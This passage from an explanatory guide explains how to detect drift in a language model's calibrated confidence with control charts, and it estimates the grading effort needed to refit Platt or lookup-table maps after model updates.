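If an answer has a corrected confidence of 68%, halving its odds gives about 51.5%. W is then ln(0.515/0.68), or about −0.28, if the answer is right, and ln(0.485/0.32), or about +0.42, if it is wrong. The total tends to drift back toward zero as long as 68% of such answers are right, but tends to climb if only 51.5% are.

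The chart signals when the total crosses a limit. To set the limit, the program simulates thousands of outcomes, assuming the map is right, and chooses a value that only a small share, such as 0.5%, of the simulated totals exceed. It repeats this at each step, so the limit adapts to the percentages the model states. Separate charts can detect a rise in the odds or a change in the slope of the map. The alternatives these charts test for have the same form as Platt scaling.

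In simulations that added one graded case at a time, Franck and colleagues detected a halving of the odds after 38 cases on average, but a tenth of the runs took more than 76. When nothing had changed, false alarms came after about 230 cases on average. A smaller change would take longer to detect, and reducing false alarms would also slow detection. Their simulated predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the delays would differ somewhat for a language model's percentages.

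Each of those cases needs a grade. A user who grades one live answer in 20 would receive about 760 answers before grading 38 of them. A program can check the average stated percentage and the share of answers that state the most common percentage every day, because neither requires grading. These measures can reveal a change in the percentages the model states, but not a fall in accuracy when those percentages stay the same.

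After an alarm, rerunning the fixed graded set helps to find the cause. If the model's results on that set have changed, the model or its settings are probably responsible. If they haven't, the new questions probably differ from the old ones, and the map needs fresh graded answers from current use. When the provider announces an update, rerunning the set without waiting for an alarm can show the effect before any user sees an answer from the new version.

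### What a refit costs

The number of newly graded answers needed depends on how much of the recalibration map has to change. If only the level has moved, about 80 are enough to refit the offset of a Platt curve with a margin of 10 points. Refitting both the slope and the offset takes about 200. A table or step function usually needs more, which is a good reason to prefer Platt scaling for a model that changes often.

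Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, according to Guo. Refitting a map on 200 answers after each of the four updates would have required 800 grades, or about 27 hours of work at two minutes each. If 70% of the answers stayed the same at each update, their old grades would still apply and the work would fall to about 8 hours. An automatic grader using reference answers could reduce it further, with a person checking a sample.

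After a small update, the old map can also substitute for some of the missing graded answers. The shrinkage formula for lookup tables still works with the old map in place of the smooth curve. Suppose the old map gives 68% for a stated 95%, and 32 of 40 new answers with a stated 95% are right. If the old map counts as 20 answers, the new value is (32 + 20 × 0.68)/60, or 76%. After a large change, such as the reversal on IMDB, the old map would pull the new one in the wrong direction and should get zero weight.

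If a provider retires the pinned version before the full set of new grades is ready, the old map's outputs are guesses for the new version. Until the grades are ready, the new version's overall accuracy is a better number to show, even if it comes from only 50 graded answers, because its margin of error is known.
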